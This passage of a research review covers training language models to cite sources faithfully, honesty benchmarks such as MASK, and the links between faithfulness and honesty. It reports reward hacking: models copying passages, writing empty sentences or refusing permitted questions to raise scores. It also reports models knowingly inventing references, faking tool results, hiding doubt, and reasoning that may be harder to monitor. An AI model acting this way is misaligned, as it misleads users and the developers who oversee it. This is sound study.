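Rewarding only the answer lowered the smallest model's faithfulness by about four points, even though its answers improved greatly. Adding the faithfulness reward raised its faithfulness above the original level. The 8B model showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the 4B model did not become less faithful, so training on answers alone can reduce faithfulness but does not always do so.

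The gains may be overstated. Three language models labeled the examples used to train the reward model to judge faithfulness. One was the Qwen judge that later scored the results, and another was a Gemma model. The trained models may therefore have learned partly to write in a way that these judges accept. However, the faithfulness reward also slightly improved the answers at every model size, and that improvement was measured without a faithfulness judge.

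### New subjects

A model that stays faithful only on the kind of text it trained on would be of limited use. Three of the research teams tested their models on other material. *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses images of pages, where a citation is a box drawn around the evidence. Each citation's score is the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The "before" figures for this system come from a version trained in a similar way but without a citation reward.

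| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 4B | Computer science papers | Biomedical papers | Author's paper chosen | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 7B | Wikipedia pages | Financial documents | Overlap with correct box | 15.4% | 37.2% |
| Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 7B | Wikipedia pages | Long documents | Overlap with correct box | 13.0% | 30.1% |
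| Tan and colleagues, 8B with reasoning | Questions about Wikipedia | Biomedical questions | Correct answers | 77.2% | 79.8% |

The improvements carried over well to other kinds of documents. The gain in finding biomedical papers was as large as the gain in computer science, although the test had only 143 sentences. For document images, the gains were slightly larger on financial and long documents than on Wikipedia pages. An LLM judge also found that the boxes supported the answers much more often, so the improvement was not limited to the boxes' size and position.

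The biomedical result in *CTRL-RAG* is weaker evidence for its particular reward, because training with a simpler reward for correct answers and for citing the labeled documents reached 80.0% in the same setting, slightly more than with the combined reward. The 30B model, however, gained more from the new reward than from the simpler one.

### Larger models

It is less clear how much these methods would help leading models. The newer methods have mostly been tested on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and model size alone can matter more than training. Gemma 4 31B, with no special training, found the author's paper 72.0% of the time, well ahead of the trained 4B model. In *GRACE*, the faithfulness reward added about ten points to the 1.7B model's score but at most three to the scores of the two larger models.

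Leading models also have different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 quoted the clinical guidelines exactly, but its quotations often left out part of the evidence. A reward like the one in *SelfCite* could help, since it favors citations that are sufficient by themselves.

WebGPT and GopherCite describe in detail how two leading laboratories trained models in 2021 and 2022 to stay faithful to their sources, but they are a poor guide to current practice. More information is public about testing than about current training, including Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 on that test, so current training does not guarantee that each new version is more faithful than the last.

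### The cost in completeness

The easiest way to avoid unsupported claims is to say less. *LongCite* gives an example from GLM-4 without special training. When the model read only the sentences a search program had picked out, its citation F1 on summaries of government reports was 91.1, the highest of any method tried. But it scored 29.0 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 65.9 when it read the whole report and did not have to cite anything.

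Prompting for citations can also make answers worse when the model reads the whole document. GPT-4o's average answer score on LongBench-Cite fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it was prompted to cite as it wrote. Training seems to avoid this drop. A Llama model trained on cited answers scored 71.7, while one trained on the same answers without citations scored 67.6. The difference was largest on government reports. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared answers by hand and suggest that numbered citations help the model keep track of which parts of a document it has already covered. Meta's own chat version of Llama did about as well on those reports without citing anything, so the safest conclusion is that citing did no harm.

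The result depends on what else the reward includes. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, the overlap of the citations on Wikipedia pages rose from 36.1% to 41.7%, but the share of correct answers fell from 60.0% to 53.2%. Developers should keep a reward for good answers alongside any reward for citations. Exact-match accuracy, which these researchers used, is enough for short answers, but a long report also needs some measure of completeness, or the model can get the maximum reward by leaving out whatever is hard to support.

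### When the source is wrong

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize a correct answer if the retrieved document is wrong. Suppose a document gives the wrong year for a treaty, but the model learned the right one in training. An answer that repeats the wrong year gets a high reward because it depends strongly on the document. An answer with the right year gets no reward because removing the document doesn't make it any less likely.

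Multiplying by correctness fixes only half of this problem. The wrong year now earns zero because it is incorrect, but the right year still earns zero because it does not depend on the document. If every answer in the group gives one of these two years, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about how to handle a bad source.

Rewarding the remembered answer instead would create a different problem, because a model's memory may be wrong or, as with the hospital's lowered dose, out of date. The best response to a suspicious source is usually to report what it says and express doubt about it, as the largest Qwen model often did with altered dates. Developers could train for this by planting errors in some documents and rewarding answers that report the source accurately and question it. They would also need plenty of documents that are surprising but correct, or the model might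 learn to doubt every source that contradicts its memory.

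## How models exploit rewards for supported sentences

A reward for supported sentences can fail even when every source is accurate. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. Training pushed the models toward three easy ways to score well: copying from the passages, writing sentences too empty to be wrong, and refusing to answer.

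### Why copying pays

A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass a check against that passage. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Before any training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words on ASQA, a set of general questions, and 4.2% of those it copied. People who labeled model answers in another dataset found a similar gap, with errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker alone doesn't explain it.

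The reward for an answer can be written as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Here *R* is the share of all sentences that the checker accepts, and ρ is the share that the model copied. The checker accepts a share *s_c* of the copied sentences and a share *s_a* of the model's own. The formula is a weighted average of these two acceptance rates, rearranged to show how extra copying changes *R*.

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 96% of those it copies, and the reward is the share of sentences accepted. If the model copies 25 sentences out of 100, the reward is 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.84. If it copies 75, the reward rises to 0.92, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable and the number of them that the checker accepts falls from 60 to 20.

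A model can also raise its score by leaving out whatever is hard to support. If an answer has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, deleting the unsupported one raises the score from 2/3 to 1.

### What training did to the answers

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, first with this reward alone and then with two common defenses. The table gives the results on ASQA. A sentence counts as empty if the checker would accept it given only the question, and the table gives the percentage of empty sentences among the supported sentences that the model wrote itself. Exact match is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the response.

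| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

When the model was trained with the reward alone, its score became nearly perfect while its answers got much worse, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence of the model's own, although the prompt had asked for answers "in your own words".

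Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copied very little, but its answers shrank to about eight words and followed a template. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Such answers earned a reward of 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

### Why the penalties didn't work

Developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original behavior, so training without one is a harsh test. With the penalty, copying stayed at its original level in Qwen3.5-9B, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. On two harder sets of questions, the two Qwen models refused between 44% and 76% of the time, while the two Llama models mostly copied more instead.

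A stronger KL penalty would probably not have solved the problem. In an idealized version of this training, the final probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.04, the value in the experiment, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 12 times more likely relative to it than before. This is true whether the extra 0.1 comes from better writing or from copying. Raising β makes both kinds of change smaller. The argument is sound, but Pham and colleagues tried only one strength of each penalty.

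The copying penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, up to 0.071 for a fully copied answer. This amount was chosen to cancel the advantage of copying in the formula above. Copying fell sharply, but the model then refused 64.5% of the questions. The average reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals.

Refusing is correct when the passages don't contain the answer, and the prompt told the models to say so in that case. But after training with the copying penalty, 47% of refusals across all four models and five sets of questions were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, compared with about 15% for the untrained models.

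### Credit for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call Authored-Sentence Credit. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. Every copied sentence gets zero credit.
3. The checker reads each remaining sentence alongside the question, without the passages. If the question alone supports the sentence, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, it gets zero credit.
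4. The checker reads the sentences that are left alongside the passages and estimates the probability *p* that the passages support each one. The credit is 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5 if *p* is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A probability of 0.6 earns 0.26, and a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85.
5. GRPO then runs as usual, except that it compares each sentence's credit with the average for all the sentences in the eight answers, instead of comparing whole answers.

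The last step matters because a copied sentence would otherwise be rewarded for being in a good answer. In samples from the untrained models, ordinary GRPO would have left the probability of many sentences unchanged. Among the rest, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the well-supported sentences the models wrote themselves. With the new method, a sentence that earns no credit always ranks last, and its own score never makes it more likely.

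The table shows averages over the five sets of questions, three of which played no part in training.

| Model | Errors in its own sentences, before and after | Supported sentences of its own per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 |

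Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, this method reduced the error rate by a median of 38% and increased supported sentences by a median of 46%, without more copying, emptier or shorter answers, or more refusals in any of them. The other training methods reduced the error rate almost as much, by medians of 31% to 36%, but nearly always with at least one of these side effects.

Most of these figures come from automated judges, and the human checks suggest a smaller improvement. For each of 250 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered, two annotators read one self-written sentence from before training and one from after. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the later ones, a reduction of about a quarter. On the same set of questions, the automated judge's ratings showed a 38% reduction. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They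 preferred the new answer in 22 pairs and the old one in 12, and the rest were ties. This result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

The method also made the models almost stop refusing to answer, even when the passages didn't contain the answer, because a refusal usually earns no reward. An LLM judge compared responses to 181 questions that the original models had rightly refused and the trained ones had answered, and it mostly preferred the refusals. This would be a serious fault in a medical or legal tool. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for justified refusals, but they haven't tested it.

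A model could also defeat the copying test by changing one word in every five. The trained models didn't exploit this. In 17 of the 20 cases, they wrote fewer near-copies than before training. But they have between three and nine billion parameters and saw each training question only once, so a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

### Earlier evidence from summaries

Researchers noticed the link between copying and faithfulness well before they trained models on such rewards. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted the examples in two collections of summaries into four groups by the share of each summary's words that came from the source. They then trained one model on each group, with no special training in faithfulness, and had people judge the results. On news headlines, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source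 and scored 71.8% for faithfulness, while the model that copied most took 87% and scored 89.2%.

Ladhak and colleagues used these models to measure how much copying alone improves faithfulness, then compared other methods against them. One existing method, which discards training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, raised the faithfulness score on headlines from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of copied words from 76% to 80%. Interpolating between the two models that copied most gives a score of about 87.8% for that amount of copying, so the method did no better than copying alone. A second method did better than copying alone on one collection but not on the other.

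But headlines can be faithful without so much copying. When people picked the best of the four headlines for each article, 98% of their picks were faithful, and only 64% of the words in them were copied. An automated selector did much worse than people, but its headlines still copied less than the standard model's and were slightly more faithful.

A reward for support can also work roughly as intended. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues rewarded one-sentence news summaries according to an entailment model's verdict, with a KL penalty. The entailment model accepted 95% of the summaries, up from 64%. The summaries shrank from 22 words to 18, and the share of words copied rose from 69% to 75%. But human raters found 57% of them fully supported, up from 27%, and thought more of them captured the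 main point.

The models' different starting points probably explain much of the difference from the results of Pham and colleagues. Most of the summaries that the original model learned from contained details that were not in the articles, so it had many real errors to remove. Qwen3.5-9B already scored 87.1 before training, which left much less room to raise the score honestly.

### Short answers and padding

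Rewards for factual accuracy create similar problems. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, regardless of how many claims it makes. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Adding a score for the number of claims relative to the original model's answer made the answers longer again.

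Training a model to be more factual can make it produce far fewer supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one model with five published methods and asked each version for biographies. The version trained with a method called FAITH had the highest precision, 37%, compared with 35% for the original model. But it made an average of only 0.4 supported claims per biography, while the original model made 12.

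Rewarding a model for making more claims encourages padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were irrelevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision. With a large reward for detail added as well, the model wrote 88% more supported facts than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

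Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce that method and found that its reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies, but the other methods that produced long answers did no better, so there is little sign that the reward had made them more common. Amatya and colleagues also trained for only a tenth as long as the original researchers, so this is a weak test of the method.

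### When readers want copied text

Copying is sometimes what a reader needs. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 people rate answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from plain excerpts to free rewording. People took more than 40% longer to check a sentence when quotations were turned into paraphrases. But the paraphrased and condensed answers were more fluent, and people generally found them more useful.

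Rewording helps more with some questions than others. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the answer made of quotations included each director's nationality but not whether they matched, while a condensed version began with "No". Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for lawyers searching for documents and for clinicians reading patient histories, and careful rewording for explaining medical records to patients, who may not understand the original wording.

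Pham and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward already suits applications that need verbatim quotation. This seems doubtful, because the training produced 14-word answers that left out much of what the questions asked for, and the reward did not require quotation marks to show which words came from the source. A developer who wants quotations would do better to ask for them explicitly and check them with a text search.

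Another approach is to control what the model copies. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning for sharing phrases with the passages that contain the key evidence and penalizes it for sharing phrases with the rest. Without the penalty, a model could earn the full reward by copying everything. The method requires training data with the key passages already marked.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains models to copy more, on the grounds that copied text is evidence of faithfulness and needs no additional check. With only 365 training examples, its model improved by 12% to 25% on a test of faithfulness to the given text. But copied sentences can mislead when taken out of context. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 news summaries made entirely of copied text, and they found at least one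 problem of this kind in 30.3% of the summaries.

Most of these problems made a summary confusing rather than false, but some changed its meaning. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect it. A summary copied all of these sentences except the one about the trash, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

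## What faithfulness scores show about a model's honesty

A person who invents a reference is usually lying, because people generally know whether they have seen the work they cite. The same isn't obviously true of a language model, which writes false references in much the same way as real ones. So what a faithfulness score shows about honesty depends partly on whether honesty is about statements or intentions.

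### Statements or intentions

Readers can use a citation to find the source for a claim and check it. If the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, the citation gives them false information about the evidence, whether the cause was a faulty memory, a bad search or an attempt to deceive.

Evans and colleagues defend a general version of this argument, proposing that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI could do at the time and the standards of the field, not on the system's reasons for making the statement.

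By this standard, an invented reference from an assistant with web search is clearly negligent, because the assistant could have checked whether the work existed. A summary that drops one qualifier from a long report is harder to judge, since even good checkers miss some of these errors.

Evans and colleagues also see practical problems with judging systems by their beliefs. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know to be false, the company has still misled the public. Research agents can fail in a similar way when one model reads the pages and another writes the report from its notes. If the notes leave out a qualifier, the report will be wrong even though neither model contradicted anything it believed. A system rewarded both for honesty and for certain false statements could also learn to believe the falsehoods.

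Ren and colleagues, whose MASK benchmark counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, object that developers often present accuracy as honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The same objection applies to faithfulness. A model may cite more faithfully just because it searches better and reads more carefully, neither of which is a moral virtue.

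Which view is more useful depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a tool to summarize its guidelines mainly needs to know how often the summaries are wrong. But a developer who wants to know whether a model would hide its own mistakes has to test whether it says things it believes to be false, and a faithfulness score is weak evidence of that.

### What MASK measures

In early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported lie rates for ten well-known models, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These figures are now out of date. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a MASK honesty score of 95.4%, the same as the best earlier Claude models. The score is the share of cases without a lie, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would be 73.4%.

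Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a MASK score, like a citation score, can improve when a model says less. None of the models in the 2025 comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question, or shown no consistent belief, at least 27% of the time.

MASK also tests a different situation from the one in which most citation errors occur. Its prompts give the model a reason to lie, for example by asking for disinformation or for statistics that suit an argument. Someone who asks for ten references on a topic wants real ones. A model could therefore refuse to write propaganda and still invent half of its references.

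MASK's labels on individual answers are open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between these labels and an LLM judge that read the whole transcript, partly because MASK checks a single statement per example and models sometimes lie about something else. The critics consider this less serious when MASK is used to compare models, its main purpose. Some evidence supports the labels. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been a lie, its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

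### Whether models know that a reference is invented

Even on the stricter view, an invented reference would count as a lie if the model knew it was invented. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for this knowledge by asking models follow-up questions about the references they had given. Models including GPT-4 often named different authors when asked again about an invented reference, but often named the correct authors for a real one. Agrawal concludes that a model can "know", in this sense, when it is making up a reference.

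This is a weak sense of knowing. The follow-up questions show that the model could have detected the problem, but not that it had done so when it wrote the reference. That is enough to meet the negligence standard, because the model could have avoided the error even without web search, but not enough to meet the stricter definition of lying.

Stronger evidence comes from the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 describes cases where the model's reasoning showed that it was knowingly making up links or references.

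Counting such cases requires a rule for separating them from honest errors. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a language model as a monitor, which reads the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct or expected answer. The monitor labels a response deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead someone. A wrong answer isn't enough, and neither is a deceptive plan that the tested model considered and rejected. If the evidence is insufficient, the monitor labels the response not deceptive.

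Under a rule like this, an invented reference counts only if the text shows that it was intentional, so the count will miss any model that knowingly invents a reference without mentioning it in its reasoning. Models may invent many other references without knowing it, for example when a familiar name leads a model to fill in details, as described at the start.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Models do sometimes invent references knowingly, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how often.

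False statements about a model's own actions are easier to classify. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "provenance omission" for cases where a model doesn't disclose that it generated information rather than retrieved it. If a user asks what a report says and the model answers from memory, the user may assume the model consulted the report. Some models go further and claim to have used a tool they never used, then present made-up results.

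A reader can check the conversation log to see whether the model opened the report or ran the tool. The model usually has that record in its input too, so it has much less excuse for a false "I checked the article" than for a misremembered page number. Developers can reduce such false claims. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that earlier Claude models frequently wrote fake tool results as if a database had produced them, while Claude Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

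### Following a false source

The difference between faithfulness and truth is clearest when the source is wrong. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write passages supporting false answers to about 1,000 school science questions. One passage supports the claim that wood is magnetic. They told the models being tested to answer using only the information in the passage.

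GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly from memory, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People who tried a sample of the questions found the passage's answer 95% of the time, so the passages were clear enough. GPT-4o is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows why truth and faithfulness need separate scores.

There is a reason to mark a model down for refusing to repeat a passage's claim that wood is magnetic. Someone checking a health leaflet for errors needs to know what the leaflet claims, and an assistant that silently corrected the mistakes would make the leaflet look reliable. A response passes if it mentions the passage's answer, so a model could report the claim, say that it is wrong and still get full credit.

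Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) show the opposite danger in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 questions about clinical trial findings and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Nine models then had to say whether the outcome with the "treatment" was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

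The models mostly accepted the altered trials and answered confidently. Even when prompted to be skeptical, every model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, than it did for the real treatments. The models expressed more doubt about the strange treatments when they weren't given the trial reports, so the reports seem to have overridden that doubt.

A support checker would probably pass most of these answers, because the altered reports do support them. The questions were also about what the studies showed, so an answer that sticks to the studies isn't a lie. The cases in which a model noticed a problem and explained it away are more troubling. In its reasoning, one model interpreted a SIM card as "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". Mo and colleagues report that models sometimes showed such awareness in their reasoning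 but rarely expressed doubt explicitly. An answer that leaves out that doubt can be fully faithful to its source without being candid with the reader.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

Honesty also requires a model to admit when it doesn't know. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. Each question comes with two versions of a text, one with the information needed to answer it and one without. A faithful model answers from the first and declines to answer from the second. A model that always answers, or never does, gets one version of each question wrong.

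A model that answers questions well may still fail to abstain when a passage doesn't contain the answer. Ming and colleagues removed the key evidence from about 2,400 passages and told models to reply "unknown" if the answer wasn't there. Accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages. One model, Phi-3-medium, answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but recognized only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones.

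Instructions to be careful can also cause false alarms. In another task, the researchers gave models two passages that disagreed and told them to reply "conflict" if they found conflicting information. Adding the same instruction to ordinary passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

Models also guess when they answer from memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. One of its scores reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting that it doesn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the release of Claude Fable 5, the model ranked first for accuracy and first on an index that balances accuracy against made-up answers, but only 15th on this score.

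A model that is less likely to guess when it lacks the answer can still make more false statements overall. Suppose one model can correctly answer 80 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on half of the other 20, making 10 false statements. A second model can correctly answer only 40 and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the other 60, making 12.

Whether guessing is dishonest again depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues don't count a statement as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, so they wouldn't call guessing lying. Evans and colleagues would object if the wording suggested much more confidence than the statement deserved, even if the statement was more likely than not to be true. A reference with authors, a year and page numbers sounds very confident. A model's guessing rate may well therefore be a better predictor than its MASK score of how often it invents references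 from memory, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### How citations affect readers

False citations do more harm if readers trust them without checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people recruited online. Each person typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were web pages that Google returned for the finished answer, so they were all post-rationalized. For some participants, the researchers replaced these pages with random ones from other people's questions.

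Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. They also report that even random citations raised trust, but this is less certain because the average ratings for random citations in their main text cover only answers whose citations people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

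Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so the share who would have read the page is probably lower. But people in a paid experiment had little at stake, and someone looking up a drug dose might check more often.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less. This could mean that checking exposed bad citations, or that people who were already doubtful were more likely to check. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, which fits their theory that people monitor what they don't trust. If they are right, the readers most likely to be misled are the least likely to check, which is a good reason to hold citations to a high standard whatever the model intended.

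### Whether one score predicts another

No published study seems to directly test whether models that cite more faithfully also lie less, or whether training a model to cite faithfully makes it more honest in other ways. The most closely related evidence is mixed.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to make up inputs it was never given or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. It also abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

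In Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, several of these qualities improved together. Anthropic reports that it hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and is less sycophantic, meaning less likely to tell people what they want to hear. Developers change many things between models, so this doesn't show that one improvement caused the other. The results for Mythos 5.1 are more informative, because a single clear exception shows that these qualities don't always improve together.

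Honesty tests don't necessarily predict each other either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Winning also depends on skill, and a model that prefers to be honest may still play well when the rules call for deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that its scores for deceptive behavior and deceptive intention rose together in most models as problems got harder, but both scores come from the same test.

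Even different qualities of the same citation are largely unrelated. Seo and colleagues graded citations on fidelity, suitability, and whether the source's purpose fitted the question. A promotional page cited in answer to a factual question would fail the third test. About 0.42% of citations failed all three, which matches the share expected if the failures were independent. Answers with more citations were more faithful to their sources, but those sources were less suitable. Fidelity probably reveals little about whether a model lies under pressure, since it reveals so little about whether the model chose a good source.

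Slightly better evidence suggests that making a model more honest can help it stay faithful to what it has been given. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal signals of Llama-3.3-70B in a direction associated with honesty. Although the adjustments came from other scenarios, they raised the model's score on MASK, a test of lying under pressure, from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The gains were largest for well-known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt. A model that stops contradicting supplied facts is more faithful in one respect, but the test doesn't show whether it would cite more accurately in an ordinary answer, without that pressure.

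Making a model more truthful can make it less faithful to the text it is given. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested methods that adjust a model's internal signals or word choices so that it more accurately states what it has learned. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. To measure faithfulness, they gave the model altered facts and asked questions that depended on them. One prompt stated that the official language of the United States was German, and the correct answer had to follow from that. The table shows results for the smaller of two Llama 2 models.

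| Method | Score on TruthfulQA | Correct answers from altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 50.1% |
| ITI | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 26.7% |

Every method made the model less faithful to the altered facts, and the one that improved truthfulness the most also reduced faithfulness the most. Bi and colleagues found that the methods made remembered answers more probable and new information less so. This is harmful when the new information is right, as with a hospital's updated dose, but might be an advantage in ordinary use when the information is false, as it was here. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of these methods retrains the model, so the results may not apply to the training methods described earlier.

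It would not be difficult to test directly whether training a model to cite faithfully also makes it more honest in other ways. Researchers who do this training already compare the model's citations before and after it, and they could run MASK and a test of guessing on the same two versions. They would need to count evasive answers separately, because a model that has learned to avoid unsupported claims may score better on all of these tests just by saying less.
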